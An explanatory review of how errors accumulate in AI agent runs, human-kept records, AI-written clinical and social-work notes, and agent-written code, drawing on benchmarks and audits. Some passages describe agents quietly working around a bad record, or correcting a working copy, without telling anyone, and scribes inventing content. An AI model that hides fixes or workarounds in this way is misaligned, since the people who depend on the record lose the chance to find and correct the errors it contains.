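An agent's input usually includes its own earlier output. If that output contains mistakes, the model may make further mistakes as a result, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. To test for it, they gave models a dictionary that assigned a number from −99 to 99 to each common five-letter word in it. In each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best model in the first test, Qwen3-32B, got through 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time.

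To find out why, they replaced the earlier answers in the chat history with their own, making a chosen share of them wrong. They measured accuracy at turn 100, counting a turn as correct if the model changed the previous total by the right amount, even if that total was wrong. Some models did worse than at the start even with an error-free history, which is an effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they too got worse when it contained errors.

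The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers.

That is encouraging, because current agents generally use reasoning models, but later experiments found that reasoning doesn't always remove the effect. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem, told them to check these, and asked for a new solution. The averages below cover fairly hard problems from four sets of competition mathematics problems.

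| Model | Correct with no draft | With one wrong draft | With two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 94% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 83% | 83% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61% | 47% | 45% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52% | 36% | 36% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 51% | 18% | 21% |

Even telling the open models that the draft was wrong didn't restore their accuracy. In a number puzzle where Cheng and colleagues could compare the structure of solutions, new attempts resembled the wrong draft more closely than attempts made without it did. The result may differ from the running totals because a wrong draft of the same problem contains a method the model can copy, unlike a wrong total from an earlier turn, which is no use for the next word.

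The two strongest models in the table lost only two or three points, and newer models have since replaced both. Other models from 2026 show some evidence of the effect. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on spatial puzzles without an earlier mistake only partly predicted its accuracy after one, with a correlation of 0.52. So an earlier mistake could make it fail puzzles it normally solved, though the correlation doesn't show how often.

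*The Cost of Failure* (2026) describes a cleaner test for agents that take actions, using ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The experimenters inserted failed actions into the agent's history but left the simulated house unchanged. One failed action lowered the success rate by 4 to 5 percentage points, and three lowered it by 8 to 9. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), after a call failed, repeating it often became a small model's most likely next action, although that call had never been the most likely one before the failure.

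Observational figures look worse but are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues cite a coding agent running on GPT-4, an old model. Its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Difficult edits are more likely to fail, so this drop would appear even if failures had no effect on the model.

*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) avoids part of this problem by comparing three runs of the same model on the same task. According to Wang and colleagues, it found that after a tool call outside the usual path (the tools that most successful runs used), the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too. Leaving the usual path isn't necessarily a mistake.

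Deleting an agent's mistakes from its history to prevent new ones doesn't remove them from the records it has edited. The main result of *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) is that the deletion does harm in such cases. For example, an agent that has wrongly merged two suppliers' records and then loses all trace of the merger will probably treat the combined entry as correct.

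The same paper cites an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which a correct note about the error raised the rate of successful correction from 35.6% to 78.7%, while an uninformative note raised it to 46.3%. Fixing one mistake may also help an agent fix similar ones later. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of those of a different type.

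### From an error to a failed run

In Wang and colleagues' three-state model, a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated run becomes clean again with probability r, fails with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated.

With q = 3%, b = 5% and no recovery, about 10% of runs get through 100 steps without failing. Raising r to 25% increases that to about 60%, because the agent fixes five out of six errors before they cause a failure. Halving the rate of new errors, without any recovery, would increase it only to about 30%. Wang and colleagues chose these values as illustrations. The model treats a run with one error the same as a run with ten, so it can't represent errors that lead to more errors unless r or b changes as errors accumulate.

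Real runs may also split more sharply into good and bad ones than independent compounding suggests. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, concludes that independent compounding is a useful baseline but not a confirmed law. It cites Vending-Bench, a test in which agents run a simulated vending machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that broke down and rarely recovered. These breakdowns showed no clear link to the model's context window filling up. The documents in Laban and colleagues' experiment deteriorated in a similarly uneven way. The survey found no general theory that predicts when a run will break down.

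So p^N poorly predicts how a long run will go. Longer inputs can make each step more likely to fail even before anything has gone wrong, and earlier mistakes can make later ones more likely. The second effect is large in small models and seems modest in the stronger models tested so far. Neither effect justifies a precise rule such as "twice the length, four times the errors". An agent that reliably notices its mistakes can offset much of both effects.

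But most of these experiments measure only whether the agent got the answer or finished the task, and a wrong tax code doesn't stop an agent from finishing. In the three-state model, b is zero for such errors. With q still at 3% and no recovery, every run completes its 100 steps, and 95% of them end with an error in the records. With r at 25%, about 11% do. The share levels off at q/(q + r), as in the stock model, with steps in place of months. A 25% recovery rate may be optimistic for an error that triggers no alarm, since the agent has no particular reason to look for it.

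## How do working records go bad, with and without AI?

People were leaving unnoticed errors in records long before AI agents began to edit them. An agent that takes over a supplier file starts with the errors already in it, so the harm it adds is the difference between the file it leaves and the one people would have left. Judging that difference requires knowing how bad ordinary records are and why.

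### Wrong entries and outdated entries

A record can go bad because somebody enters or changes it wrongly. It can also go bad without anyone touching it, when the facts it describes change. For example, if a supplier moves its account to another bank, the bank details on file become wrong.

*Report on Data Quality in Biobanks* (2018) uses "timeliness" to mean the delay between a change in the world and the matching change in the record. Its example is a patient's weight, which a doctor needs when prescribing a drug and which may have changed since the last weighing. *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), an actuarial textbook, lists this kind of decay separately from mistakes made when data is first entered. It also lists errors that arise when people move, clean or combine data, such as the wrongly merged printing companies in the supplier file.

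Only a wrong entry or a wrong change is the agent's own error. If the agent's job was to fix a supplier's tax code, an outdated phone number in the same entry isn't its mistake, unless the supplier's email about the new number was in the inbox the agent was supposed to process. In the stock model, changes in the world would be a second inflow of wrong records, which would continue even if the agent never made a mistake.

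It can be hard to tell when each part of a record was last checked. Many systems date a record by its last edit, so an agent that changes one field makes the whole entry look recent, even if nobody has checked the address for six years. Similarly, a doctor who copies yesterday's hospital note into today's gives yesterday's medication list a new date.

### How bad are the records that people keep?

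The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, did one of the more careful audits of working records when it checked the FBI's criminal history records for *An Assessment of Alternatives for a National Computerized Criminal History System* (1982). Kenneth Laudon, a contractor on the audit, later wrote about the country's criminal records in *Data quality and due process in large interorganizational record systems*.

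The FBI kept a large manual file and a smaller computerised one. The auditors took 400 records from each file, all of which the FBI had recently sent to police forces, employers and others. Nobody logged requests to the manual file, so the auditors collected those records from the outgoing mailroom. They picked one arrest from each record and asked the local district attorney what had happened in the case. Many offices didn't reply or couldn't find the case, which left 168 arrests from the manual file and 165 from the computerised one.

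| | Manual file | Computerised file |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests verified | 168 | 165 |
| Court outcome missing after more than 120 days | 49 (29%) | 45 (27%) |
| Charge, outcome or sentence wrong | 34 (20%) | 32 (19%) |
| Complete, accurate and unambiguous | 43 (26%) | 74 (45%) |

The auditors counted only one problem per record, so the true share with a wrong charge, outcome or sentence may be higher than a fifth. The remaining records were ambiguous or incomplete in other ways, or were missing an outcome whose date was recent or unknown.

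An entry with a missing outcome is out of date. The arrest was correct when the police reported it, but a court later decided the case and nobody told the FBI. Someone the court acquitted still appears in the file with an arrest and no result. The FBI thought many of the wrong charges had a similar origin, because prosecutors often change the charges after an arrest and the changes don't always reach the file. So most of the damage in these two files probably came from missing updates, and less of it from clerks' typing errors.

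OTA also printed the date of every late outcome, providing rare evidence of how long errors last. Half of the 49 outcomes missing from the manual file were at least 29 months old, and the oldest dated from December 1964, almost 15 years before the audit. These ages are minimum durations, since the errors were still there when the auditors found them. A snapshot like this also catches long-lived errors more often than short-lived ones, so the typical error may have been shorter-lived than the typical one in the sample.

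State criminal history files were no better. *Data Quality of Criminal History Records* (Belair, 1985) reviewed the audits available at the time. A 1977 audit in New York found complete outcomes recorded for only 27% of 2,210 arrests, and some outcomes had taken up to five years to arrive. A 1983 audit in Illinois found no outcome recorded for nearly 59% of about 1.24 million arrests. Around 19% of records were inaccurate in Illinois, and around 19% were inaccurate or ambiguous in New York.

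None of these figures separates serious errors from trivial ones. In OTA's count, a criminal sentence recorded slightly wrong and an acquittal recorded as a conviction would each be one inaccurate record. So the audits can't show whether many tolerable mistakes or a few bad ones did more harm.

The best-known recent figure for errors in business records comes from *Assessing data quality* (Nagle, Redman and Sammon, 2020), which analysed 75 assessments from a wide range of organisations. On average, 47% of recently created records had at least one critical error. Only 3% of the assessments reached the study's minimum acceptable score of 97% error-free records.

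In *Only 3% of companies have data that passes quality standards tests*, Becker's Hospital Review describes how managers took the last 100 units of work their department had completed, chose 10 to 15 important fields, and marked the obvious errors with their teams. If 47% of records had at least one error, and errors in different fields were independent, about 4% to 6% of fields would be wrong. An agent that gets one edit in 200 wrong (0.5%) would look very good by comparison.

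That comparison is rough, though. The managers chose which fields counted as critical, and they graded their own departments. They marked only what looked wrong to them, so a plausible but false bank account number would have passed. And because the records were new, the figure gives some indication of how often errors entered them, but almost none of how many of those errors remained a year later.

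### Why some records stay right

A company's records of customer addresses usually stay more accurate than its records of customers' fax numbers. Orr (1998), in *Data Quality and System Theory*, explained this kind of difference by treating a database as part of a feedback loop. Somebody acts on an entry, notices that the result is wrong, and corrects the entry. On this view, the quality of data depends more on how people use it than on how carefully they collected it, and data that nobody uses won't stay correct for long. Data also won't be much better than its most demanding use requires. If a firm uses addresses only to work out which region a customer is in, the house numbers can all be wrong without anyone noticing.

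The criminal records fit this account fairly well. Belair reports that one expert told a conference that "the cop on the street" cares about arrests but not about court outcomes. In a 1977 survey of 18 states, 12 estimated that their files held at least 90% of the arrests they were supposed to hold, but only seven estimated that they held at least 75% of the outcomes. However, this may also be because police reported their own arrests, while outcomes had to come from courts, which were separate organisations with little reason to help. The survey doesn't show whether outcomes were missing because they weren't used or because courts didn't cooperate.

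Feedback also tends to be one-sided. Customers complain much less often when a firm undercharges them than when it overcharges them. If a supplier's price is wrong in the supplier's favor, only the firm's own staff are likely to object, if they notice. The errors that survive are therefore a biased sample of the errors people make, and when amounts of money are added up, errors that started out in both directions may no longer cancel.

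Sometimes the people who suffer from an error have no contact with those who made it. *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan et al., 2021) describes a form of this problem called a data cascade. Shortcuts in collecting or labelling data at the start of an AI project cause trouble much later, often once the system is in use, when the cause is difficult to trace. Of the 53 people interviewed, who built AI systems for high-stakes fields in India, parts of Africa and the United States, 92% had experienced at least one cascade. The study was about training data, but a wrong tax code can distort a finance director's spreadsheet ten months later in much the same way.

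Orr's account implies that once agents become the main readers of a firm's records, a file could have thousands of readers a day and still get almost no corrections. A purchasing manager who rings a supplier and gets a wrong number will probably correct the file, since she expects to ring again. An agent that emails the same supplier and gets an automatic "this address no longer exists" may find a newer address in an old message, use it, and finish its task without changing the file. Every agent that reads the entry afterwards repeats the workaround or fails to find one.

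But the theory doesn't require the reader to be human. An agent could be a more demanding user than any clerk if its instructions told it to compare each entry with the source document and report every mismatch. Its effect on the record depends on whether it sees evidence from outside the file and can act when an entry conflicts with that evidence. If one agent summarizes a record and a second agent reads only the summary, the record is used heavily without any feedback on its accuracy. This remains a prediction, since no experiment seems to have compared the same file under human and agent readers yet.

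### Clinical notes written with AI

Doctors' notes are the best-studied records that AI now helps to write. An ambient scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note, which the clinician then reads and signs. The scribe usually has less freedom than an agent, but a later doctor relies on the note the way an accountant relies on a ledger.

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations, some recorded in British and American clinics and some scripted. They verified 618 errors in 565 notes, about 1.1 per note. That number depends heavily on what counts as an error. Twelve search passes produced 13,678 candidate errors, or 24 per note, and a filter for importance left 5,898, or about ten per note. Two AI models from different families then tried to refute each remaining candidate, under instructions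 to reject every one they defensibly could, and 618 survived. Without that last stage, the count would have been almost ten times as high.

Estimates of how often AI scribes invent things are also hard to compare. *Beyond human ears* mentions hallucination rates of around 1% to 3%, but notes that some studies count only factual inaccuracies while others include omissions and clinical inconsistencies. A scribe with a reported rate of 1% is therefore not necessarily a hundred times better than one with 1.1 errors per note.

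Published audits also differ on whether scribes mostly leave things out or mostly put wrong things in. Omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors in the earlier audits that Fox and colleagues reviewed, but 23.1% in their own. Much of this difference may arise because the share of omissions falls when an auditor finds more errors of other kinds, even if the scribe leaves out just as much. Only one of the earlier studies counted how many notes had an omission. The figure was 18%, close to the 15.4% that Fox and colleagues found.

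An AI auditor may also miss omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reproduces instructions for an AI reviewer of clinical notes to check each item worded differently from the transcript for inventions, misrepresentations and conclusions that go too far. Because these checks start from what the note contains, they could miss a symptom that the patient mentioned but the note left out. Fox and colleagues used AI models to confirm the errors they counted, so their count of omissions could be too low for a similar reason, though the close match with the earlier study is some reassurance.

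In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, an AI scribe that could see as well as hear recorded simulated interviews about patients' medicines. It got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong, or 2%, compared with a human's transcription. Only ten of the errors were omissions. Nine of the other 36 were wrong dates of birth, which a receptionist would probably catch. The scribe also recorded a 145 mg tablet as 160 mg, and wrote "nil known" for a patient with an allergy to prawns, which a later reader would have no reason to question. The average severity of the errors is a poor guide to how serious the allergy error was, and all of them would have looked equally tidy on the page.

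Fox and colleagues found a related problem in one consultation. The clinician mentioned a treatment and then explicitly took it back, and two of the products recorded it as care the patient had received. A single case can't show how often this happens. But a false record of treatment could affect the next decision, for example if another doctor thinks the treatment has already failed and moves on to something stronger.

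Doctors would not necessarily do better alone. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes, with one note in each pair by a clinician and the other by an AI scribe for the same appointment. The clinicians' notes scored slightly higher for accuracy (4.83 out of 5 against 4.67), but the scribe's notes scored much higher for thoroughness (4.56 against 3.94) and higher overall. With only 18 pairs, the accuracy gap could easily be due to chance. The pattern is still plausible, because busy doctors leave things out and software that writes down more has more opportunities to write something false. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* also describes omissions as particularly common in existing documentation.

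If scribes do replace some omissions with false statements, the effect on later care isn't obvious. A gap in a note may lead the next doctor to ask the patient again, while a confident false statement usually won't. But the doctor can't ask about a gap they don't notice, and a more thorough note gives them more to compare with what the patient says.

A larger limitation is that most of these figures describe drafts or notes produced in a test, and the number of errors that remain in the medical record depends on what the clinician corrects before signing. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, doctors who checked a random selection of their own notes reported that the scribe infrequently invented or omitted information, and considered it safe as long as somebody examined each note before submission. Self-audits probably miss some of what an outside auditor would find,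 since a doctor who overlooked an error once may overlook it again. To measure accumulation, researchers would have to follow signed notes through later visits and see which errors spread into new notes, which these audits did not do.

### Social workers' case notes

The evidence for social work is weaker. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, studied AI transcription tools that turn recorded conversations into case notes. According to Browne Jacobson's *AI transcription in social work records* (2026), the institute's researchers interviewed 39 social workers from 17 local authorities, along with senior staff who bought or evaluated the tools. Interviews can show what kinds of errors occur, but not how many there are per note, and the study had no human baseline either.

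The social workers liked the time the AI transcription tools saved them. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026), written for the institute, says the tools could give them considerably more time with people in their care, but that outputs could have serious consequences if nobody reviews them properly. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports that the institute warned of invented content and "harmful misrepresentations", and said individual social workers could face professional or legal consequences for them. The institute also called the current approach to evaluation "limited and light-touch", according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*.

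Orr's argument gives some reason to worry more about these notes than about clinical ones. A pharmacist may catch a wrong dose by questioning it, but there is no similar check on a sentence that makes a mother sound more hostile than she was, and the person best placed to object may never read it.

### What has slowed the decay

The most obvious remedy is to block bad entries before they are recorded. When Papua New Guinea moved its health reporting to an electronic system, the designers used compulsory fields, drop-down lists and format rules. *Transforming the health information system using mobile and geographic information technologies* cites an independent review, which concluded that storing data and producing summaries automatically had probably reduced errors across hundreds of sites.

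Such rules catch a missing date more easily than a wrong one, and like the screens on military personnel records, they can also cause errors. Court clerks in the United States had to fit whatever a judge said into fixed legal categories, and one of the experts in Belair blamed this for some of the wrong outcomes. The FBI returned about 11% of fingerprint cards because the prints were too poor to classify, and in many cases the police never sent better ones. Illinois had already received many of its missing court outcomes, but its computer couldn't accept them because they arrived out of order, for example before the prosecutor's charges.

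Reconciliation means comparing a file with another source and following up the differences. For criminal records, this meant listing the arrests that still had no outcome and asking the courts about them. In the 1977 survey of 18 states, all seven that estimated they had at least 75% of outcomes ran a formal system of this kind. The other 11 had no such system, and their estimates ranged from 10% to 70%. However, these figures are officials' own guesses, and states that monitor their records may well be better organised in other ways.

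Faster reporting seems to have helped too. By 1980, New York State was receiving 80% of the outcomes from New York City, where courts reported by computer terminal, and 61% of those from places that reported by mail. Nationally, the average reporting rate rose from about 52% in a 1970 survey to 65% in 1979, then stalled, reaching only 66% in 1982.

Part of the trouble was the size of the backlog. By 1985, the FBI had records on more than 22 million people, and raising its reporting rate by one percentage point would have required almost 850,000 more outcomes. The other part was that the state offices that kept the files were responsible for their quality but, as Belair points out, seldom had the legal authority or the money to make police and courts report. He judged that the most important remedies were making quality a priority, better relations with the courts, automation and adequate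 funding, and that none was enough on its own.

A person who quietly fixes an error may leave its cause in place. Health Data Management's *Are You a Bystander to Bad Data?* quotes a warning about this from Thomas Redman, one of the researchers behind the 47% figure. If the person who finds a mistake doesn't tell whoever created it, other users of the same data may not spot it, and the source goes on producing more errors. An AI agent creates the same problem when it corrects a supplier's address in its own working copy without telling anyone.

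Evidence that routine use keeps data accurate is encouraging but limited. In *Using health data for decision-making at each level of the health system*, most community-level respondents in an Ethiopian vaccination program strongly agreed that using data for decisions can improve its quality, but this is the opinion of people who work with the data. *Lessons Learned From the Capacity-Building and Mentorship Program* measured accuracy in 11 Ethiopian districts. Over two years of mentoring and feedback, the share of health facilities whose figures were within 10% of the correct value rose for most of the indicators tracked. The program changed several things at once, so the improvement can't be attributed to data use alone.

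Agents could help most with reconciling records. The National Center for State Courts notes that staff in many US states still search by hand for missing court outcomes, which can work but is costly and depends on unstable funding. Maryland has instead tried to automate the error reports. An agent could check every open arrest against the court's register each night, but it would need a register that someone else keeps accurate and permission to change the arrest record when the two differ.

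## What do small compromises do to software, and do coding agents add to them?

Programmers often have nothing to check source code against, the way clerks can check an arrest record against the court's register. A program can deteriorate through hundreds of small edits that all work, because each may leave the code a little harder to change, a problem programmers call technical debt. Researchers have tracked it across many successive edits by AI agents, so software offers some of the most direct evidence on whether small flaws accumulate.

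### Borrowing time

Cunningham (1992), in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, compared releasing the first version of code to going into debt. His small team made a program that helped investment managers track short-term securities, and they rewrote its older parts many times as new types of security appeared. Code that nobody had rewritten could work well and satisfy the customer, but too much of it made the program "unmasterable" and eventually too rigid to change.

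In this comparison, the principal is the rewrite the team has put off, and the interest is the extra time people spend working with the unimproved code. Suppose a firm's invoice software has to handle a second currency. A clean version takes ten days. Copying the existing code and adjusting the copy takes six, but every later change then takes half a day longer because someone has to make it twice. Replacing the copy with a clean version takes five days.

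If the firm drops the second currency after three changes, the shortcut has taken 7.5 days of work instead of ten. If it replaces the copy after two changes, the total is 12 days, so it has spent two extra days of work to have the feature four days sooner. If it leaves the copy in place for 20 changes, the total is 16 days and rises with each further change.

Cunningham therefore thought that a little debt was useful as long as the team repaid it promptly. He compared the traditional approach of designing the whole program before writing any of it to paying the full price in advance. He thought that never repaying the debt could bring a whole engineering organisation to a standstill.

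### How debt differs from a wrong record

The stock model from the supplier file applies fairly well to software. New shortcuts add to the stock, and rewrites reduce it. A shortcut keeps slowing work down until someone replaces it, just as a wrong bank account keeps receiving payments until someone corrects it.

But code with technical debt may never produce a wrong result, whereas a wrong tax code is an error from the day the agent enters it. The harm from the copied invoice code depends on how often someone needs to change it, and there is none if nobody ever does. A random sample is enough to estimate the number of wrong entries, but it is less useful for measuring debt because a reviewer has to guess which functions (the named blocks that make up a program) will need changes.

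A team can also take on technical debt deliberately to save time, whereas nobody enters a false tax code in a ledger for that reason. Cunningham's programmers knew what they were putting off. When an agent takes a shortcut, the person who asked for the feature may see only that it works, so the firm takes on debt without anyone having decided to. Such debt is more like a silent error than the kind Cunningham had in mind.

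Software is in some ways easier to repair than business records such as a supplier list. Programmers normally keep every earlier version of their code, and a good set of tests can show whether a rewrite has changed what the program does. An overwritten supplier entry may have neither safeguard.

### Agents that build on their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when agents keep extending programs they wrote themselves. It has 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight stages, called checkpoints, with 196 in total. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text. Later checkpoints ask it to support JavaScript and C++, then to search by the structure of the code, then to fix what it finds, and finally to support three more languages. An agent that assumes Python throughout its code at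 the first checkpoint has a lot to rewrite at the second and fifth.

At each checkpoint, the agent gets the new requirements and the files it left behind, but not its earlier conversation. It never sees the tests. The requirements cover only what the program should do, so the agent has to decide how to organise the code. SlopCodeBench is therefore a carry-forward test, in which the agent builds on its own output. Many coding benchmarks start every task from code that people wrote, so agents don't have to deal with the results of their own earlier decisions.

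Orlanski and colleagues measured two kinds of deterioration. The first, erosion, is the tendency to cram more and more logic into a few large functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity (CC), which counts the independent paths through a function and so goes up with every added "if". Each function f gets a mass that combines its complexity with its number of source lines (SLOC):

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

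erosion = mass of all functions with CC above 10 / mass of all functions

Suppose a program has ten small functions, each with 25 lines and a complexity of 5, and one large function with 100 lines and a complexity of 20. The small ones have a mass of 25 each and the large one has 200, so erosion, the large function's share of the total mass, is 200/450, or 0.44. If an agent adds a feature with ten branches and 44 lines to the large function, erosion rises to 0.59. If it instead puts the feature into two new functions, erosion falls to 0.40.

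The second measure is the share of lines that are redundant:

verbosity = lines that match a wasteful pattern or duplicate other code / all lines

Orlanski and colleagues wrote 137 rules for spotting wasteful patterns, such as a variable that the program uses only once.

Across 15 models from six companies, erosion rose during 77% of the runs and verbosity during 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions in a program went from 3.6 to 23.7. Duplication rose by 96%, while wasteful patterns became only 0.3% more common per line, so nearly all the growth in verbosity came from copied code.

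In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a 38-line main function that used a standard Python tool to read the user's options. By the eighth checkpoint, the function had grown to 240 lines, and the agent had replaced the standard tool with seven nearly identical pairs of branches to handle seven options. The function's complexity rose at every checkpoint, from 13 to 92. This gradual build-up fits the thesis. In Laban and colleagues' editing experiment, by contrast, the losses were sudden, and models preserved Python files unusually well.

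No agent finished a whole problem without failing a test. GPT 5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. This is a strict measure, because each checkpoint repeats all the earlier tests, so one early mistake can cause failures at every later checkpoint. GPT 5.5 passed all the new tests at 28.1% of checkpoints, and the tests of the main features at 66.8%. So the main features often worked while something less prominent, such as the handling of an unusual input, was broken.

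### Telling agents to write clean code

The standard instructions in these runs asked only for a program that met the requirements. Orlanski and colleagues tried two other prompts on three GPT models. An "anti-slop" prompt listed habits to avoid, such as huge functions and needless checks. A "plan-first" prompt asked for a plan before any code and, at the end, for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does).

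The anti-slop prompt reduced average erosion by 34% to 58%, depending on the model, and verbosity by 28% to 36%. The code started out cleaner but mostly still deteriorated about as fast as before. The one exception was GPT 5.4, whose code improved from start to finish under the anti-slop prompt. The share of checkpoints with no failed test fell slightly, by an average of 2.4 percentage points with the anti-slop prompt and 3.6 with the plan-first prompt. Both prompts together raised the cost per checkpoint by an average of 12%.

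The wording of the anti-slop prompt may explain part of the continued decline. From the second checkpoint on, it included the instruction to "focus only on adding in the new features", which would discourage agents from reorganising old code. This can't be the whole explanation, because code also deteriorated under the plan-first prompt, which contained an explicit request for refactoring and no such instruction. Still, no agent in the experiment had a turn solely for cleaning up code.

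### Is people's code any better?

Orlanski and colleagues calculated the same two measures for 473 open-source Python projects, from hobby programs to major frameworks. They took up to 30 commits (saved sets of changes) from each project's history, 13,667 in all.

| Code | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects, latest version | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Agents, average over all checkpoints | 0.68 | 0.44 |
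| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT 5.5 with the anti-slop prompt | 0.21 | 0.21 |

On average, the agents' code was twice as eroded as the projects' code and 2.3 times as verbose. But with the anti-slop prompt, GPT 5.5's code was less eroded than the average project's and about as verbose. That prompt, a short list of instructions, reduced the model's erosion by about as much as the gap between the best and worst models under the standard instructions. Much of the difference between agents and people in this comparison may therefore come from what the agents were asked to do.

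Newer models do not always write tidier code. Erosion fell from 0.73 for GPT 5.2 Codex to 0.49 for GPT 5.5, but rose from 0.70 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.76 for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced all four models.

People's code deteriorates too. Verbosity rose over the history of 68% of the human projects, compared with 75.5% for agents, and erosion rose in 53%, compared with 77%. Verbosity in agents' code also grew 6.6 times as fast per checkpoint as it did per sampled commit in the human projects, and erosion grew five times as fast. These rates are hard to compare because a checkpoint and a commit are different amounts of work. A checkpoint adds a whole feature to a small, new program, while a sampled commit may come an afternoon or two years after the previous one, in a program so large that one bad function barely changes the average.

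A high verbosity score doesn't always mean bad work. Hugging Face's Transformers library scored 0.45, slightly above the agents' average, because it has a separate implementation for each family of models. Programmers may have good reasons to write code this way, since a change to one model then can't break another.

### Does messy code slow down later work?

Erosion and verbosity matter to a firm only if they make later changes slower, more expensive or less reliable. In SlopCodeBench, a program's erosion at one checkpoint had almost no correlation with its pass rate at the next (−0.018) and only a weak one with the next checkpoint's cost (0.167). Program length predicted both better, with correlations of −0.212 and 0.502. Length accounts for about 25% of the variation in cost, and erosion for about 3%. Orlanski and colleagues tried nine versions of the erosion formula, with different thresholds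 and weights for length, and none predicted much better.

The link with length isn't surprising, since an agent has to read more of a long program however well organised it is. So the easiest warning sign for a manager to watch may be how fast the code is growing.

As the programs grew in SlopCodeBench, the agents' average cost per checkpoint more than doubled from start to finish, and the share of checkpoints where the main features worked fell from 64.6% to 35.5%. Problems in the agents' earlier code may have caused this, but the later features may also simply be harder, and if a run crashed, every remaining checkpoint counted as a failure. A better test would have an agent add the same fifth feature twice, once to its own code and once to a clean program with the same first four features. SlopCodeBench has no such comparison because its purpose was to make agents build on their own code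 throughout.

Eight checkpoints are also few for this purpose. Cunningham worried that programmers would lose their understanding of a program as unimproved code accumulated, but no person had to understand the code in SlopCodeBench.

### Open-source projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied real projects over a longer period, looking at those that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent that can change many files at once. Projects that use Cursor sometimes contain a settings file for it, so the researchers searched the code-hosting site GitHub for these files and used the date of each project's first one as its adoption date. They found 806 projects, most of which adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, and matched them with 1,380 similar projects that had not adopted it.

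They then compared how the two groups changed over time, using a method called difference-in-differences. If warnings rise by 40% in the adopting projects and 10% in the others over the same months, the method attributes roughly 30 percentage points of the rise to Cursor. It assumes that the adopters would otherwise have developed like the other projects. This is more plausible because the two groups had followed similar paths before adoption. But a team that tries Cursor may also be planning to write a lot of code, which could increase warnings even without Cursor.

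| Monthly measure | Average change after adoption | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +29% | About two months |
| Warnings from an automatic code checker | +30% | Throughout the six months shown |
| Total complexity of the code | +42% | Throughout the six months shown |

Projects added lines three to five times as fast in the first month, but were back to about their usual rate after the second. He et al. found no clear effect on the share of duplicated lines, although duplication was the main problem in SlopCodeBench.

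Most of the extra warnings and complexity came from the extra code. In a second analysis, which held program size and the pace of work constant, Cursor had no clear effect on warnings and raised complexity by only 9%. In terms of the stock model, flaws per line stayed about the same while the number of lines went up. This makes maintenance harder for a team that hasn't grown, but it doesn't show that the agent was much more careless than a person.

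The second analysis also estimated how this kind of debt affects later development. Doubling a program's complexity, with its length and other conditions held constant, was associated with about 39% fewer lines added the following month, and doubling the warnings with about a third fewer. He et al. report these reductions as 64.5% and 50.3%, but this appears to be an arithmetic error. Their model uses logarithms and has a coefficient of −0.718 for complexity, so a doubling multiplies the lines added by 2^−0.718, or 0.61.

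By the same formula, the 9% of extra complexity would reduce the lines added by about 6%, which is far too little to explain why the early gain in speed disappeared. Complexity would have had to roughly quadruple to cancel the gain. He and colleagues think it more likely that many developers got frustrated and stopped using Cursor. Projects where people kept adjusting the Cursor settings continued to produce more code, which supports this explanation. Warnings and complexity also rose more in projects with heavier use.

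Lines added is a crude measure of progress, because good work may make a program shorter. The projects were mostly small, with a median of three contributors, and a company that reviews every change may catch more problems. The models are old, and many projects in both groups were probably using other AI tools.

The 473 projects in Orlanski and colleagues' sample show little sign that AI tools are quickly ruining open-source code in general. In the 321 projects with enough commits to compare the periods before and after January 2024, median erosion within a project rose by 0.014 and verbosity by 0.002, and 59% of the projects became more eroded. These changes are small, and some of them would probably have happened anyway as the projects aged. But the sample mixes projects that use agents heavily with others that may not use them at all, so it could hide a large effect in a minority of projects.

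### Would a maintainer accept the change?

Human review could keep much of this debt out. The maintainers of an open-source project decide what goes into it, and they can refuse a change that works but makes the code worse. METR (2026) found that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agent-written changes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming issues. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human programmers, had no chance to revise their work after comments.

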